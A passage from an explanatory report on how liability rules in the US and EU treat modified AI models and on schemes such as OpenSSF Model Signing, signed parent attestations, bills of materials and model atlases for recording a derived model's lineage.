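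Much of this disagreement is about causation, which can be partly tested. Suppose the bank's model rejects equally qualified applicants from one group 12 percentage points more often than others. If the base model shows the same gap on the same applications, the fine-tuning probably didn't create it. If the base model's gap is only one point, most of the difference arose later. Without the base model's name, the applicant cannot run this comparison and the modifier cannot use it as a defence. Responsibility is harder to assign when a modifier removes safeguards, because the base developer built the harmful ability and the modifier made it accessible.

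Commenters disagreed on how to divide liability. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group, asked NTIA to reconsider product liability for AI, with testing and certification for open models. According to ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024), the group wanted closed developers to bear more responsibility than open ones, while the think tank R Street and industry groups such as the Center for Data Innovation wanted an "agnostic" approach to both. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) asked that any liability for insecure software preserve the incentive to develop open models.

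A lighter burden for open developers makes sense if openness lets others find and fix faults. That argument is weaker for a derived model with no named parent, because outsiders can inspect its weights but can't easily connect them with what people already know about its base model.

### US policy after the report

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. NTIA's report was only advice, so the revocation cancelled no rules about derived models, but it removed the policy the report was meant to support.

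The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open weights more strongly than NTIA had. It called for the government to encourage open models and treated the decision to release one as the developer's. The two administrations ended up fairly close on restrictions. The Action Plan did not require modifiers to name the models they start from.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

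The European Union has gone further in defining a modifier's duties. Its AI Act imposes obligations on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and in July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who counts as one. According to wording quoted by the news site PYMNTS, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

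In its guidelines, the Commission presumes that a modification changes a model significantly if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the assessment is still case by case, and that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold. The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission put off enforcement until 2 August 2026, which has now passed.

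Cursor's Composer 2 shows how the calculation works. A Cursor vice-president said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. If the base took 100 units, the total was 400 and Cursor's own training took 300, which is three times the base's training compute and nine times the threshold of about 33 units. This estimate relies on a rough public figure and is not a legal finding about Cursor.

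Most modifications are far smaller. If a developer trains a base model on 15 trillion tokens and somebody fine-tunes all its weights on another 100 million, the fine-tuning uses roughly 1/150,000 of the original compute, because each token takes about the same compute in both cases. An adapter would use somewhat less. To reach a third of the original compute, the modifier would need about 5 trillion tokens. A merge or a quantized copy would almost never use that much.

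The threshold also depends on the original model's training compute, which is often unrecorded. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a modifier doesn't know this figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For a base model without systemic risk that was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit would be 10²⁴ if the compute were known, but the substitute is about thirty times lower.

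In a chain of derivation, three companies could each add a fifth of the first model's compute, for a total of 60%. If regulators assess each step separately, none of the three becomes a provider, although the last model may differ considerably from the first.

Providers must publish a summary of their training content, even for open-weight models. The Commission's template for this summary asks providers who modified an existing general-purpose model to name that model. But the threshold for becoming a provider is so high that the publishers of most adapters, merges and quantized copies don't have this duty.

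The EU's new Product Liability Directive separately covers liability for damage caused by products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would protect many hobbyists but not a company that builds their model into something it sells. It applies to injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the rejected loan applicant would have to rely on discrimination law instead.

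## Proposals to sign models and record their lineage

The maker of a derived model knows which base model it started from. If it recorded this at the time in a form others could check, nobody would have to infer it later with statistical tests. Several projects propose ways to do this, most of them using digital signatures.

### How signing works

The most developed scheme is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

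1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It writes the file names and hashes in a list.
3. It signs the list with the publisher's private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
4. The publisher releases the list and signature as a separate file alongside the model.
5. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list.

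If anyone changes a weight after the model is signed, the hash of the file containing that weight no longer matches the one in the signed list. An attacker could write a new list of hashes but couldn't sign it with the publisher's key.

The user still has to know whose key made the signature. Publishers can use ordinary keys or company certificates, but the default is Sigstore, an open-source signing service. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the service issues a certificate that ties the signature to the publisher's existing online account and expires soon after the signing. A public log permanently records each signature, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name. Users must also specify the account they expect, or a valid signature from a stranger would pass. For IBM's Granite models, for example, the company's *Signature verification* page gives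 the address to check for as Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

A public log of account names may put off hobbyists and people who publish anonymously. OMS also accepts a bare key, which needs no account. A pseudonymous publisher can use one key to prove that the same person signed several models. But if one model's record turns out to be false, the publisher can discard that key and start again with a new one.

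A few large companies sign their models. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reports in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that IBM signs all versions of Granite 4.0 on Hugging Face, and OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that the AI company Cohere also signs its models. IBM calls signing an experimental feature, and the listing for Sigstore's signing program, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), classes it as alpha, an early stage of development.

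### What a signature leaves open

The Coalition for Secure AI points out that if a company signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a different model as that company's work. Lost provenance is usually the reverse problem, in which a company presents somebody else's model as its own. If Moonshot had signed Kimi K2.5, its signature would not have covered Composer 2, because Cursor's further training would have changed the hashes. Cursor could then have put its own valid signature on Composer 2.

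A base model's signature can't be used to verify a fine-tune, merge or quantized copy. If an adapter is published separately, the signature still verifies the base model but doesn't cover the adapter.

A signature is not evidence that a model is safe, either. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Yet it claims in the same paper that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is wrong. A developer can use a signature to show that a harmful file is not the one it released, but if it did release the file, a claimant can use the signature as evidence against it.

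### Adding the parents

The maker of a derived model can link it to its base by signing an attestation that gives the hashes of the parents and the new model, the operation, and the tools used. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) includes an example for quantized models that records the hash of the original weights, the quantization method, the hash of the result, and the name and hash of the quantizing program. Sharif submitted the document to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it was one person's draft and expired in October 2026.

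Suppose a laboratory publishes a base model, a start-up fine-tunes it, and a hobbyist quantizes the start-up's version. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Model | Hash | Signer | Signed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | b7 | Laboratory | We published b7 |
| Fine-tuned model | f2 | Start-up | We made f2 by fine-tuning b7 |
| Quantized model | q9 | Hobbyist | I made q9 by quantizing f2 to 4 bits |

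A buyer who downloads the quantized model hashes it, gets q9 and checks the hobbyist's signature. The hobbyist's statement leads to f2, and the start-up's statement leads to b7. The laboratory's signature confirms that b7 is its model, so the buyer knows who vouches for each step.

If the start-up signed nothing, the buyer can still confirm that the hobbyist named f2 as the parent, and can download the start-up's model to check whether its hash is f2. But no signed statement connects f2 to b7. The start-up's model card may name the laboratory, and an ancestry test could support that claim. If the start-up has deleted its model and no copy survives, the buyer has no file to compare with f2.

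A false statement about a model's origin is harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose the start-up names c4, a different laboratory's model with a more permissive licence, as the source of its own. Because c4 is real and validly signed, every signature in the chain passes, and the buyer's software shows a complete lineage that ends at the wrong laboratory.

The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signers can lie. In its scheme, buyers decide whom to trust and withdraw that trust from anyone who makes a false claim. A signed false claim is also better evidence of deception than a blank field, because the start-up would struggle to explain it as an oversight. But someone has to detect the false claim first, for instance by comparing the start-up's weights with those of both laboratories.

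Records can also disappear as a model changes hands. In the online discussion *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, the developer ralphbean describes a company that downloads a model, checks it and passes it on internally with all, some or none of the original attestations. The maker's signature could cover the attestation files, so that deleting one would invalidate the signature. But if all attestations share one file, adding a later one would also invalidate it. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean therefore recommends that buyers refuse any model that lacks particular attestations from particular signers. This will work for buyers who can choose another model.

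### Repeating the step

If buyers can quantize f2 themselves and get q9, they don't have to take the hobbyist's word. Liu and Tsai (2026) tested how often this is possible in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, using 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized models on personal computers. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the quantization reliably, although the source weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the settings used to build the quantizing program.

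Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four well-documented repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. They also needed to know the precision chosen for each table of weights and a setting that controls whether the program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With both details, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. The rounding difference is tiny, but it can change the scale chosen for a block of weights and therefore the stored numbers. Standardising the setting would barely reduce quality. In the one model they checked, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.750 with the standard setting and 10.744 without it.

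Before quantizing a model, many publishers run it on sample text to estimate which weights matter most, and save the estimates in a calibration file. When Liu and Tsai repeated this for one model with the same text, their values typically differed from the published ones by only about 0.005%, but using their own file changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 tables. A useful attestation therefore has to include the calibration file's hash, and the publisher has to release the file.

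An exact match proves that the hobbyist quantized f2 honestly, but it proves nothing about f2 itself. An attacker can design full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization, and a buyer who repeats the quantization will reproduce the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because the buyer would need the training data and closely matching software and hardware.

### A merge with two parents

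The attestation for a merge has to name every parent and its proportion. For the toy merge of fine-tunes A and B, which had the weights (0.51, −0.99, 0.28), the maker would list both parents' hashes and "half each". A buyer who has A and B can repeat the calculation. If only A's maker signed an attestation, the buyer can trace A to its base but has no signed record of where B came from. A merge of 65 models needs 65 chains of signed records, one for each parent.

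A merge can pass the arithmetic check even if its stated history is false. Suppose whoever merged A and B wants to hide them because their licences forbid commercial use. They double the merged weights, subtract the base model's weights (0.50, −1.00, 0.25) and get (0.52, −0.98, 0.31). They publish the result as their own fine-tune and sign a statement that the merge is the average of that fine-tune and the base. That average is (0.51, −0.99, 0.28), so the buyer's check succeeds, and the signatures are valid too. An ancestry test might expose the deception, because the invented fine-tune would still resemble A and B.

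### Other ways to record or recover lineage

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats for software are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation introduced in 2010 to track licences, and CycloneDX, which the security organisation OWASP introduced in 2017. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* explains that both organisations are extending their formats to AI, to cover datasets, hardware and processing as well as models. The two formats are about equally good for recording lineage. SPDX can mark one component as the descendant of another, and CycloneDX has a "pedigree" field for ancestors. Neither format guarantees that the entry is accurate, and anyone can edit it if it is unsigned.

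IBM Research suggests that companies withhold this kind of information to protect their methods or avoid copyright lawsuits. Those are mostly reasons to keep training data private. Naming the parent model reveals much less, so a company could fill in that field and leave the others blank.

Publishers are more likely to keep records if software writes them. In Liu and Tsai's sample, 62 files contained calibration details because the quantizing program adds them automatically. Only 19 model cards gave the program's release number, and 18 of those came from two publishers that use standard templates.

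*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a paper by Intel researchers, takes automatic recording much further. It describes a system that hashes every file that enters or leaves a training job. The job runs in a protected area of the processor, which signs the record. Each record contains the hashes of its inputs' records, so the records link into a chain automatically. This makes it harder to name a false parent, because the system hashes the file that the job actually loaded. But a company could still alter a base model elsewhere, then bring it into the system as a new model with no history.

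Apache Sourcelume provides a common format for recording a training dataset's origin, custody and licence, and a registry to store the records. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) described its progress on 10 November in *Tiny model, full provenance*. A newer type of record lets a model's producer list the datasets it used and how much text came from each. The producer can mark the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. Sourcelume does not check whether the entries are true. The list could help show what a modifier changed, but a lineage record would still need to name the parent model.

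All these schemes need someone to make a record when a model is created, and about three million models are already on Hugging Face. Their developers could sign the old files now, but that would only protect the files from later changes. Where the developer is unknown or has lost interest, others will have to infer the parent model. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) propose this in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. Their Model Atlas, unrelated to Intel's system, is a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow is an operation that turned one model into another. They drew a first version from declared parents and want to fill the gaps by analysing weights. Inferred arrows are estimates, and an error near the top of a family would give every descendant a false ancestor.

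| Scheme | Who must act | Main cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signatures | Publishers sign, users verify | Hashing every file; managing identities | In use at NVIDIA, IBM and Cohere |
| Signed parent attestations | Maker of each derived model | Keeping exact files, settings and tool versions | Draft formats |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Publishers | Staff time and disclosure | AI versions still developing; IBM has released partial data for Granite 4.0 |
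| Intel's Atlas | Companies that run training jobs | Special hardware; under 8% extra training time in early tests | Prototype, tried on two models |
| Apache Sourcelume | Producers of datasets and models | Documenting every dataset | Tried on one public text collection; sample code for models |
| Model Atlas | Researchers or hosting sites | Analysing the weights of millions of models | Map of about 63,000 models; methods can't yet handle the whole site |

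### Checks by hosting sites and buyers

The hardest problem is publishers who want to hide a model's parent. They can upload the model unsigned or sign a record that leaves the parent out. Supporters of signing usually reply that it should be so easy and common that a missing signature looks suspicious.

In an experiment described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google had Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, sign each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. This removes nearly all the work for hobbyists. Hugging Face had no such feature in late 2025, though the OMS developers hoped to persuade it to add one. But automatic signing only proves which account uploaded the file. To record lineage, a site would also have to ask uploaders for the parent model and check their answers.

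*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) proposes that a trusted authority on a hosting platform check a model's claimed lineage by comparing the model with a certified copy of its claimed parent. If the publisher claims no parent, the platform would have to search its whole collection. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 27,311 new models a week on Hugging Face in 2025. If most were original and a test wrongly flagged 1% of those, the platform would falsely accuse well over a hundred publishers every week. It would be fairer to ask the publisher of a matching model for an explanation than to remove the model.

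Buyers can apply pressure more selectively, through contracts. The bank in the loan example could require its supplier to name the parent model in a signed attestation and to pay compensation if the statement proves false. A contract also works for products like Composer 2, whose customers receive no files to hash. A government could set the same condition for its own purchases, which would be more specific than the disclosure NTIA recommended.

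Signed lineage is still mostly an idea. OpenSSF planned in early 2026 to bring signing to more hosting sites, but neither it nor the Coalition for Secure AI names a site or buyer that requires signed lineage. NVIDIA comes closest by signing all its models, but this covers only its own models, and the signatures don't have to identify a parent model.
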